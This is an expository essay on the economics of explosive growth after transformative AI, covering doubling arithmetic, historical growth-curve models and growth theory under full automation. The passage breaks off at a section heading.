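# How fast an economy could grow after transformative AI, and what that growth would do to the Earth and other planets

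## Growth rates, doubling times and what a lower bound claims

Economic growth is the rise in what an economy produces from one year to the next. The world economy currently grows by a little over 3% a year. The October 2026 edition of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, as The Korea Times reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The fund had forecast 3.1% for 2026 in its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* and 3.0% in July. Newspapers report revisions as small as the tenth of a percentage point between the July and October forecasts.

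A small literature discusses growth ten or more times faster. Its starting point is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of these authors have in mind AI that makes full automation possible, the state in which machines can do every task needed for production, physical and mental, without human workers. Production today needs people, and no factory can make more of them. Under full automation an economy could build its workers along with its machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the economic theory, conclude that automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts a number on it: output could double about once a year. (Damon Binder is a researcher at the funder Coefficient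 Giving. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.)

Different evidence bears on whether such a rate is possible, how likely it is, and what it would use up.

### Rates and doublings

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in each equal period of time. If it starts at Q and grows at a continuous rate g per year, after t years it is Q × e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. It has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g. Over a single year the quantity multiplies by e^g, which is close to 1 + g only when g is small.

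| Continuous rate g (per year) | Change over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | +3% | 23 years |
| 0.26 | +30% | 2.7 years |
| 0.32 | +38% | 2.2 years |
| 0.59 | +80% | 1.2 years |
| 0.69 | +100% | 1 year |
| 16 | about 9 million times as much | 16 days |

The row for 0.59 is the easiest to misread. A continuous rate of 0.59 means growth of about 80% a year, which doubles the economy in 14 months. A reader who takes it for 59% a year will expect doubling to take a year and a half. The economist Philip Trammell gave a similar example in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, a recorded conversation with the researcher Anson Ho. An economy that grows 30% each year is about 700 times larger after 25 years, but if 0.3 is the continuous rate, it is about 1,800 times larger.

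Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. They take about 234 years at 3% annual growth, but only ten years if the quantity doubles every year. An industry that runs on one power station at the start of that decade would need about a thousand by the end, unless it used less power per unit of output. Exponentially growing use also exhausts a fixed stock abruptly. Each doubling period consumes about as much as all earlier periods combined, so a deposit that is half gone lasts only one more doubling period.

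Explosive growth usually means growth in world output of 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. The threshold goes back to a 2021 report by Tom Davidson. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a stricter definition that requires real gross world product, the inflation-adjusted output of all countries, to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 50 and it then rose to 70 in a year, that 40% growth would not count. The 30% threshold is a convention, and nothing in particular happens to an economy that crosses it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a critic of both works equates 30% growth with output doubling every two to three years, which he calls unprecedented even for poor countries that are catching up fast.

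### What is supposed to grow

"The economy doubles" can refer to at least four quantities, and they need not move together.

Growth in the news usually means growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Because GDP measures value, it can rise without the economy using more material. A better medicine may contain no more chemicals than the old one, and a program needs hardly any more material to serve a million extra users. Trammell thinks modern growth consists mainly of new and better kinds of goods, whereas growth in the distant past consisted mainly of more people. The blog essay *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues instead that higher productivity means faster product cycles, with new smartphones at ever shorter intervals, and so more material passing through the economy.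 That is true of phones if people replace them faster, but not of growth in general, because the material needed for each extra dollar of GDP depends on what people buy. Under full automation, however, much of the new output would be machines and factories, so the essay's conclusion that growth uses more material fits that case better, though for a different reason than faster product cycles.

GDP has another weakness, which matters little at 3% growth a year but a great deal in a transformed economy. To compare years, statisticians average the growth of all goods, weight each good by its share of spending in that period, and link the periods into a chain. Doubling the quantity of a good adds roughly 50% to that year's real GDP if the good accounts for half of all spending, but roughly 10% if it accounts for a tenth. Total measured growth therefore depends on the order of events. Trammell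 imagines two histories of the United States that start identically in 1950 and end identically in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Measured growth over the 75 years can differ between them. He says it can in principle take any value unless people all have the same unchanging tastes and spend their income in the same proportions however rich they are. He concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity". Ho objected that physics also has quantities that depend on the path taken, such as the work done on a system. The dispute is partly about the word "quantity", but either way a single GDP figure gives little information about an economy in which most goods are new.

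Trammell suggests that full automation could coincide with modest measured growth. New goods start out expensive and take a small share of spending. Their share rises as they get cheaper, then falls once people have nearly all they want, as happened with food. If machines made one good after another almost free, each would drop out of the growth average just as its quantity soared, and the statistics would mostly reflect goods that were still fairly scarce. Trammell thinks this could keep measured growth near today's level for a while, but he would find it strange if it did so indefinitely.

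This is why Binder measures physical output, such as the steel, machinery and electricity that industry produces. He doesn't convert it into GDP because the prices needed for the conversion would be among the first things to change. There is no natural way to add tonnes of steel to numbers of robots, so any index of physical output depends on how its parts are weighted. The weights affect measured growth while some industries are growing faster than others, but not in the steady state that his main calculation describes, where every industry grows at the same rate and so every index has the same doubling time.

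Energy use is a convenient measure of growth because it has a single unit. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which models the transition from today's economy, calls energy production "probably the best single proxy for overall economic size". Energy use is also the measure most directly tied to what growth would do to a planet, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat.

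Computation can grow faster than all of these. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. At those rates, a fixed budget buys at least eight times as much effective computation after two years, with one doubling from chips and at least two from algorithms. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. Only chip production has to expand through more factories, so a forecast that AI computation will double several times a year is not evidence that steel production will grow that fast.

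### Bounds and forecasts

The maximum feasible rate is the fastest growth that technology and physical inputs allow if people arrange the economy for growth. Nobody knows what it is. An author can try to set a lower bound on it by describing a way of producing things that would reach a certain rate, or an upper bound by finding a reason why no method could go faster. A forecast, by contrast, is a claim about what will happen, so it also has to cover choices, politics, and whether and when the technology arrives.

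If a driver takes a car round a track at 150 kilometres an hour, we know its top speed is at least 150. We can't tell from that how fast it will go on the way to work tomorrow.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) takes the production methods of the United States in 2017, replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, and calculates how fast such an economy could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything. After allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, Binder gets 0.59 per year. He calls this a "conservative lower bound" for anyone who expects AI to improve technology as well. The reasoning is sound, because an economy that gains new methods can still use the old ones, so its maximum growth rate cannot fall. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets industries choose again among existing and historical methods, which raises his central estimate to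 between 1 and 2 per year. The 0.59 figure is still a valid lower bound, but a loose one. Upper bounds need a different kind of argument, such as the thermodynamic speed limits that Binder discussed on Forethought's podcast.

The calculation is conservative in only some of its assumptions. Holding technology fixed lowers the estimated growth rate, but other assumptions could raise it. These include a robot body for $30,000 and a middling estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain, for which plausible values span a factor of ten thousand. When Binder makes both costs ten times higher and keeps plants running at today's hours, the economy still doubles in just over two years, before he counts delays and depletion. The largest assumption is full automation itself, and someone can doubt that it will ever come while accepting all of the arithmetic.

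Saying that an economy could at least double its output yearly means that its fastest feasible growth rate is no lower than about one doubling a year. Actual growth could still be slower. In Part 1 of his August 2026 essay, Binder also works out a case in which people consume part of the output, and growth there is 0.32 per year, barely more than half the bound. The essay's changing verbs make it easy to mistake the bound for a prediction. In the headline, AGI "will" set off an industrial explosion, while in the subtitle a fully automated economy "could double its output roughly every year", and a few paragraphs down the verb is "would".

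Binder does not always keep the two apart himself. He writes in Part 1 that predictions of slow growth are implicitly predictions that full automation will not happen, but an economy could automate everything and still grow slowly because its owners preferred to consume or its government restricted building. The August essay itself discusses regulation as a possible obstacle. He has reasons for expecting competition to wear down such restraint, but these are claims about politics, which the input-output tables cannot support. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. He commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible "but say very little about its likelihood", which seems right about the calculations.

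Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth before the end of the century, but warn against much confidence in the number. Jones and Tonetti, in a paper they describe as very preliminary, project that faster automation will leave output only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060, because tasks that people still perform limit the gains from automating others. Neither forecast contradicts a feasible growth rate of 0.59, because an economy could be able to double its output every 14 months once fully automated, but take 35 years to reach full automation.

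The argument that full automation would lead to using planets as raw material depends on several further claims. AI first learns mental work and then, with robots, physical work. Davidson and Hadshar expect the automation of physical work to start later and go more slowly. Automated factories then build more automated factories, a process Davidson and Hadshar call an industrial explosion, and output grows as fast as the stock of machines can copy itself. Better technology shortens the copying time. If owners keep reinvesting, growth eventually meets the limits of ores, fuels and land on Earth, and of waste heat, because nearly all the energy used turns into heat that the planet has to radiate to space. Industry then expands into space, and in the most far-reaching proposals it takes planets apart for material. Some of that material would go into a Dyson swarm, a large number of separate collectors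 orbiting a star and capturing much of its light, and some perhaps into computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Each claim needs its own support. For example, an economy could double every year for five years, becoming 32 times larger, and then stop growing without taking any planets apart.

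## What past accelerations of growth suggest

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Medieval economies took centuries to double, and the earliest doublings probably took millennia. The oldest argument for expecting much faster growth is that growth has sped up enormously before, so it could do so again, and the size of the earlier jumps may be a rough guide to the size of the next.

Researchers disagree about whether past economic growth is better described as a few long phases, each with its own steady growth rate, or as a single trend in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger.

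### Hunting, farming and industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson looked for a small number of exponential curves that together reproduce world output over two million years. He used 54 estimates of output, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived the early ones from population figures. Early output can be estimated this way because for most of history people lived close to subsistence, so output was roughly the number of people times a fixed income.

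Hanson prefers a version with only three curves. He adds the growth of the largest animal brains in the fossil record as an earlier phase.

| Phase | Doubling time | Speed relative to the phase before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
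| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 9.2 so far |

Hanson then assumes that the next change of phase will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of roughly 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The slowest of these corresponds to a continuous growth rate of about 16 per year. In Hanson's example, the new phase first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before.

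The start of the next growth phase is harder to date. If each phase increases output by about the same factor, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings differently gives 2067 or 2075.

The idea behind the curves is that many activities grow faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down once the rest of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one reshapes the whole economy, and total growth rises to match its growth. Such an activity can grow for a long time before it noticeably affects total growth. An automated sector that doubles every year or two would add only about half a percentage point to world growth when it made up 1% of the economy, and about five points when it made up 10%. Steady growth today is therefore weak evidence against a new phase of faster growth.

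Hanson's 6.3-year doubling time for the industrial economy is a weak estimate, because the world economy has never doubled that fast. It is the doubling time that his fitted curve approaches. His model puts the midpoint of the transition from farming to industry in 2020, when growth should be halfway between the two phases' rates, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth averaged 3.6% a year from 2000 to 2019. De Long's series includes an allowance of about 0.7% a year since 1800 for better and more varied goods, but that is too small to explain the difference.

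Hanson also tried adding exponential curves together, which fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7% for the version he prefers. The sum needs a fourth curve, with a doubling time of 58 years, that doesn't match any obvious phase of history. Its doubling time is 15 years for industry and anywhere from less than three weeks to four years for the next phase. When Hanson fitted both versions only to data up to 1900, the sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold. So the forecast of a doubling within weeks depends on how he joins the curves, and the method that produces it did worse in his own test. In his abstract of December 2000, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

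### One accelerating curve

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population estimates. In their equation, the growth rate rises with population, and population reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They picked the day as a joke, but the curve fit the data they had.

Economists have since worked out why growth might behave like this. Unlike a plough, an idea about ploughing can be used by any number of farmers at once. A larger population contains more people who might have such an idea, and the idea then lets everybody's land feed more people, who have further ideas. Michael Kremer modelled this loop formally in 1993 and tested it on a million years of population estimates. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) extended the approach from population to world output.

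In a plain-language account for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Roodman gives an example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy then adds four units to each input instead of one, raising each from 2 to 6. Tripling labour, machines and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36. Output therefore grows ninefold in the second generation, compared with fourfold in the first.

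A curve of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date because the doublings come faster and faster. The Slate Star Codex essay *1960* (2019) gives the example of an imaginary population of 100 million in the year 1 that doubles by 1000, again by 1500, again by 1750 and again by 1875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The intervals of 1,000, 500, 250, 125 years and so on add up to 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings would happen by about the year 2000.

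Roodman's basic equation, leaving out decay and chance, is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, each doubling of the economy also doubles its growth rate, as in the population example. Any B above zero leads to infinity, and the time remaining is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate.

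Roodman's main data run from 10,000 BCE, when he estimates world output was $1.6 billion (4 million people at $400 each, in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. Population figures come mostly from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and incomes since the year 1 from Angus Maddison. His model also includes random shocks to growth at every moment, so a plague or a late invention changes the later path of output. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Actual output then mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulations. From 2019 onward, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the model is right, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

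Errors in the ancient figures hardly change the projected date of the growth explosion. When Roodman lowered every estimate by its margin of uncertainty, which for 10,000 BCE meant dividing by 2.7, he got 2050. Raising them all by the same margins gave 2043. The choice of data matters more. With De Long's figures, cut off at 2000, the median explosion date is 2022, and with world population alone it is 2175. The model fits output per person so poorly that the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

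Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. He takes an infinity as a sign that the model has left out something that starts to matter, such as the time inventions take to spread, changes in how much people invest, or the natural resources that production uses up. When he added depletion to a related model, output shot up as before and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that output might someday "spike or plunge".

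### Testing the two readings

Hanson extrapolates from three speed-ups, but only two of them are between human economies. The other compares the brain size of animals with the output of hunters, which he admits are not directly comparable. The two human cases are also uncertain. His doubling time for hunters rests largely on two early population figures, ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman points out that the first comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which people today descend, and that others may have been alive at the time. The second appears to contain an arithmetical error. Multiplying the density and land area in the original source gives 9.65 million people, more than twice the 4 million that Roodman assumes for 10,000 BCE. If 9.65 million is right, the hunting phase would show no growth over its last 740,000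 years. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor", though he still forecasts an economy that doubles every month or faster within a century or so.

Roodman's single curve fits more recent and better data poorly. When he fits it only to earlier history and uses it to forecast what came next, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and output since 1990 is toward the low end. The Industrial Revolution looks like a break with the past. In the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a critique of the accelerating curve, Roodman conceded that growth may well speed up in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more of them. Garfinkel also doubts that growth was steadily exponential within each earlier phase.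 Among the alternatives to a smooth curve, he thinks the most likely is that growth before industrialization was irregular and stayed below a rough ceiling.

Evidence from England also favours a break. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity in this period, because they rose when plague killed workers and fell when the population recovered, so the paper corrects for population. It finds no productivity growth before 1600, then growth of 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. An earlier draft gave 3% and 6%, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. England is only one country, and Roodman's curve describes total world output, but 350 years without productivity growth fits poorly with the idea that growth rose gradually throughout.

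Even 5% per decade is only about 0.5% a year, which is slow for an industrial revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output to land becoming less important in production. The supply of land was nearly fixed, so as long as most production needed it, each additional worker or tool had less land to use and added less output. Coal probably did much to loosen this limit, since a mine supplies heat that would otherwise take a large forest. Growth took off partly because production came to depend less on an input that nobody could make more of. This is a closer parallel to full automation than any growth curve, because labour is now the input that industry cannot manufacture. The parallel can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because that depends on what becomes scarce next.

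Both readings also predict faster growth today than the world has. Applied to Roodman's curve, the formula for the time remaining implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026, when the IMF expects 3.1%. An obvious explanation is that one link of the idea loop broke. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, because richer parents chose to have fewer children. Higher output still paid for research, but it no longer produced more people to do it. Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that AI able to replace workers could restore the loop, because higher output would then buy more AI workers.

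The link between population and growth is less clear in individual countries. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew steadily, by an average of 1.7% a year. Roodman thinks no theory explains this steadiness as simply as the idea loop explains acceleration. That is a reason to doubt that steady growth must last, but it also means that nobody fully understands why growth stopped accelerating.

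In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses von Foerster's failed projection as a warning. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence will improve itself explosively, but the same doubts apply to forecasts of output. Many things grow at an accelerating pace for a while and then level off, so anyone who projects the acceleration forward needs a reason to think it will last. Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving at the expected pace only because spending rose enormously.

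Roodman answers that output can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, if the resources for finding them grow fast enough. He measures the difficulty with an exponent, which is zero if past discoveries make no difference to what a research budget achieves and negative if they make further progress harder. In his worked example, growth remains explosive at any value above −9, and the value estimated from American data since 1930 is about −3. The margin is wide, but the example assumes that population, skills and machines all grow with output. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against simply extending the historical growth curve. It is weaker against the argument that machines will make up for the missing population growth, though that argument needs support from outside the historical record.

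### Ratios and percentage points

Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) raised a more basic objection to Davidson's report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, though he accepts that growth sped up a great deal. We can show this speed-up without ancient statistics. American income per person is now about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. At 1.7% growth a year, income rises 100-fold in about 270 years. If it had grown at that rate for much longer, the ancestors of today's Americans would have had too little to survive.

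Davidson reasoned that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, another tenfold rise to 30% has some precedent. Jones rejects this step because the ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case, though, growth rose by about three percentage points. In Jones's view, history shows that annual growth can rise by three points but has no example of it rising by thirty.

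Davidson replied with an imaginary debate between two economists in 1600. One notes that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3% and won't rule out 3%. The other answers that growth has only risen by about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% would mean centuries of progress in a decade. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson agreed that the exact ratio is fragile, and proposed counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which excludes arbitrarily low rates. He claimed only that the tenfold argument should stop people from dismissing 30% out of hand.

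The example is easy to argue with hindsight, but a similar argument about population growth in 1968 would have failed. With only two accelerations on record, we can't tell whether the ratio, the difference or neither will repeat. Past accelerations are a precedent for another large one, but they don't establish how fast growth would be. Hanson's own calculations give doubling times from 1.3 weeks to four years.

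Jones also finds it hard to imagine how rich people would become. By his rounded figures, 25 years of 30% growth would make people 1,000 times richer (the exact figure is closer to 700) and so repeat all the economic progress in history ten times over. Davidson answered that some people already consume $1 million a year, about 100 times average world output per person, and that bringing everyone to that level in 18 years would amount to 30% annual growth. This makes the level of consumption easier to imagine, but not the speed of reaching it. Much of what the very rich buy is land in desirable places and other people's time, and neither becomes more plentiful when everyone has more money. Jones adds that faster growth would make equipment and skills obsolete at an unprecedented pace, and that their owners would try to block that growth. Most of the world's people live in countries that have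 not managed to use the technology that already exists.

National growth records fall well short of these rates. China's official figures average roughly 10% a year for the three decades after 1978, which doubles an economy about every seven years, and Japan came close to that pace in the 1950s and 1960s. Small countries have grown much faster for a year or two when they began producing oil, as Guyana did in 2022 with growth of more than 60%, but they relied on foreign companies to build the equipment and on the rest of the world to buy the oil. Roodman regards very fast national growth as catching up with richer countries, which ended in Japan once it neared the technological frontier. Fully automated economies would have no richer country to copy. But China and Japan had to train and house a human workforce as they grew, so we can't tell from their records how fast an economy could expand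 if it built its workers in factories.

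## What growth theory predicts when machines replace labour

Economists can model an economy that builds its own workers, even though none exists yet. They write an equation for how output depends on machines, people and technology, and then assume that machines replace the people. In the simplest version, the growth rate depends on only three numbers.

### Growth without a labour limit

A factory with a hundred workers gains little from a second set of machines if it has nobody to run them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital (machines, buildings and equipment). In the standard textbook formula, where owners of capital receive about a third of all income, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26%. Doubling capital also doubles wear, so replacements take a growing share of output until they absorb all saving and growth stops. Trammell and Korinek explain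 that rich countries have kept growing because technology has made labour about 2% more productive each year.

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Doubling the machines then doubles the workforce as well, so output doubles. Output Y is proportional to capital K:

Y = K/v

Here v is the capital-output ratio, the value of capital needed for one dollar of yearly output. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share d of its capital wears out each year, capital rises by sY − dK per year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

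g = s/v − d

Capital no longer meets diminishing returns, so growth continues at this rate for as long as the three numbers stay the same.

With v = 3 and d = 0.05, an economy that invests a quarter of its output, about the share the world invests today, grows by roughly 3% a year. If it invests everything, it grows at 0.28 per year and doubles in under two and a half years. From the same starting point, the textbook economy with a fixed workforce and unchanging technology eventually stops growing. Its output rises by 29% in total if it invests a quarter of output, and to about 2.6 times its starting level if it invests everything.

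Full automation doesn't produce explosive growth by itself. At today's investment share and a capital-to-output ratio of 3, the economy would grow at about today's rate, though without needing new technology. To grow by 30% a year, it would have to invest 94% of its output, or lower the ratio to about 0.8 while still investing a quarter of its output.

A ratio of 3 is an average over the whole economy, including houses, shops and offices, which do little to produce more machines. An economy arranged for growth would build fewer of them. Automation could also push the ratio up, because statisticians don't count workers as capital but would count the robots that replaced them. This addition may be small. Erdil and Besiroglu put American capital at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, and estimate that the computing hardware to match one worker costs about $15,000. Hardware for the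 whole workforce would then cost about $2.5 trillion, and robot bodies at Binder's price of $30,000 each would add another $5 trillion. A single average also doesn't show which industries supply which others. Input-output tables do, and economists can use them to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand with a given set of production methods.

Erdil and Besiroglu also ask how cheap AI workers must be to cause explosive growth without any new technology. In their model, AI workers and other capital are separate inputs, labour has a weight of 0.7, and investment can add to both inputs. Growth passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. At $15,000 per worker, investing 20% of output is enough. If investment takes a few years to produce AI workers, growth is only slightly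 slower.

This is consistent with the 3% above because cheap AI workers would lower the capital-output ratio. An economy that invests 20% of its output and grows by 30% a year has a ratio of about 0.7. The ratio can fall that far because $15,000 of hardware would do work that now yields more than $100,000 of output a year.

The $15,000 figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It combines hardware prices from around 2023 with an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, and it leaves out robot bodies. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter on the long-run economics of AGI, cites a range of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. Even at the bottom of that range, an AI worker would have cost $150,000, and the economy would have had to invest its entire output to reach 30% growth. But if computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, the same hardware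 will cost a tenth as much in less than seven years.

Hanson reached a similar conclusion in 2001 by adding machine workers to an ordinary growth model. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, expensive AI systems first take the jobs in which they have the greatest advantage over people, and eventually most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at 40% a year. His result therefore depends on chips continuing to improve at that pace.

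This can happen even if robots never get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek show that if someone can build machines that do all work at some constant cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. The argument doesn't establish when, and if the machines are very expensive, wages could take a long time to rise enough.

### Automated research

For growth to keep accelerating rather than stay at 28% a year, the capital-output ratio has to keep falling, so that machines take less and less time to build copies of themselves. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. Better technology could shorten the time machines need to copy themselves, and machines could speed up the research behind that technology.

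Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A × K^β

where A is the level of technology. If β is 1, this is the same as Y = K/v, with A equal to 1/v. Technology improves through research:

growth rate of A is proportional to I^λ / A^φ

where I is investment in research. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when it gets more resources, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Growth accelerates if

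λ/φ + β > 1

If the sum is exactly 1, growth can continue at a constant rate. If it is less than 1, growth fades unless something else keeps it going, such as a growing population.

If research investment doubles and stays at its new level, technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from work on the United States by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, so doubling research eventually makes the economy 25% more productive. Today β is about a third, which is capital's share of income. The sum of λ/φ and β is therefore about 0.65, which is below 1, so reinvestment alone can't sustain growth. Full automation raises β to about 1 and the sum to 1.32. Doubling capital and research then multiplies output by 2.5, and each doubling of the economy takes about 20% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes two and a half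 years, the second takes two.

Growth would still accelerate with β as low as 0.68, so the argument holds even with fairly strong diminishing returns in production. But it holds only if machines do both production and research. Trammell and Korinek point out that automating research alone has uncertain effects. It may speed up growth if many machine researchers can usefully work in parallel, but they may all have to wait for the same experiment.

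Davidson's 2021 report relies on the same loop between output and research. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model is the same type of model and simulates investment in computing, automation and economic output together.

In a model by Restrepo, an economist at Yale, full automation doesn't make growth accelerate. Computers in the model can eventually do any work, though the amount of computation needed varies by task. For physical work, he counts energy along with computation. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless the economy does more of that work or its value rises without limit. Possible examples include producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. The economy can keep growing without more of what he calls supplementary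 work, which might include hospitality and the arts.

Computation grows in this model while the number of people doesn't. If people alone did some bottleneck work, it would hold back everything else, so computers eventually take part in all of it. Leaving out supplementary work that only people do, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total computation, H is the computation it would take to replace human workers, and A is now the output from one unit of computation. People and machines add to each other's output instead of multiplying it. As Q grows, H stops mattering, and output grows exactly as fast as computation.

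When AI also does scientific research, Restrepo still finds steady exponential growth rather than an explosion. But he takes the growth of computing power as given, which leaves out the feedback loop in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, where a larger economy can fund more AI workers, who make it larger still. The absence of an explosion is therefore partly an assumption. Calculating the growth rate from his model also requires a separate forecast of how fast the world will add computing power. By his figures, computing power must grow a great deal before it dominates production. He estimates the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 people if a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second.

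### How close to constant the returns must be

In his critical essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond objects that the predictions of models with constant returns depend on β being exactly 1. Accumulating machines eventually stops producing growth if β is even slightly below 1, and output accelerates towards infinity if it is slightly above. He considers such models useful as thought experiments but too sensitive to β to support a forecast.

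Hammond is right about the mathematics, but growth can take a long time to stop. Suppose β is 0.95 because the economy also needs land and natural resources, which Trammell and Korinek say receive less than 5% of income. If the capital-output ratio starts at 3, a quarter of output is invested and there is no new technology, growth stops when the ratio reaches 5. At β = 0.95, the ratio rises by only 12% each time capital grows tenfold, so capital can grow about 27,000-fold before growth stops, though more and more slowly. At β = 0.8, it can grow only 13-fold. Hammond's objection therefore matters a great deal if returns clearly diminish, but very little if they are nearly constant.

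Trammell and Korinek calculate that when machines do all the work and land receives 5% of income, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technical progress, so technical progress of 1% a year would eventually support growth of 20% a year. At today's capital share, the same formula gives a multiple of 1.5. The calculation assumes that resources keep the same share of income however scarce they become relative to machines. If production requires a resource that machines can't replace, that resource's share of income rises towards 100% and growth stops.

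Hammond also argues that extra AI workers would add less and less. He compares them with migrant workers in Qatar, who are so plentiful that, in his view, one more adds very little. In models of full automation, this would also happen if only the number of workers grew, but returns are constant because factories and equipment multiply along with the workers.

Hammond's doubts about research are harder to answer. In his example, a pizzeria uses its profits to find better ways of making pizza and gets more productive as it grows. Eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help make those. Increasing returns in one business therefore need not add up to increasing returns for the economy, and Hammond expects the value of 0.32 to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. Nobody has observed research on close to the scale these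 models reach, so historical estimates can't settle whether he is right. Even if he is, growth under full automation need not fall below the constant-returns rate, because copying an existing factory requires no new ideas.

He expects AI to raise growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine it staying at 30% a year, partly because of demand. If owners spent all their income on more capital, he thinks production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This is a reason to doubt that owners would reinvest so much, but it leaves open how fast the economy could grow if they did.

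### Weak links

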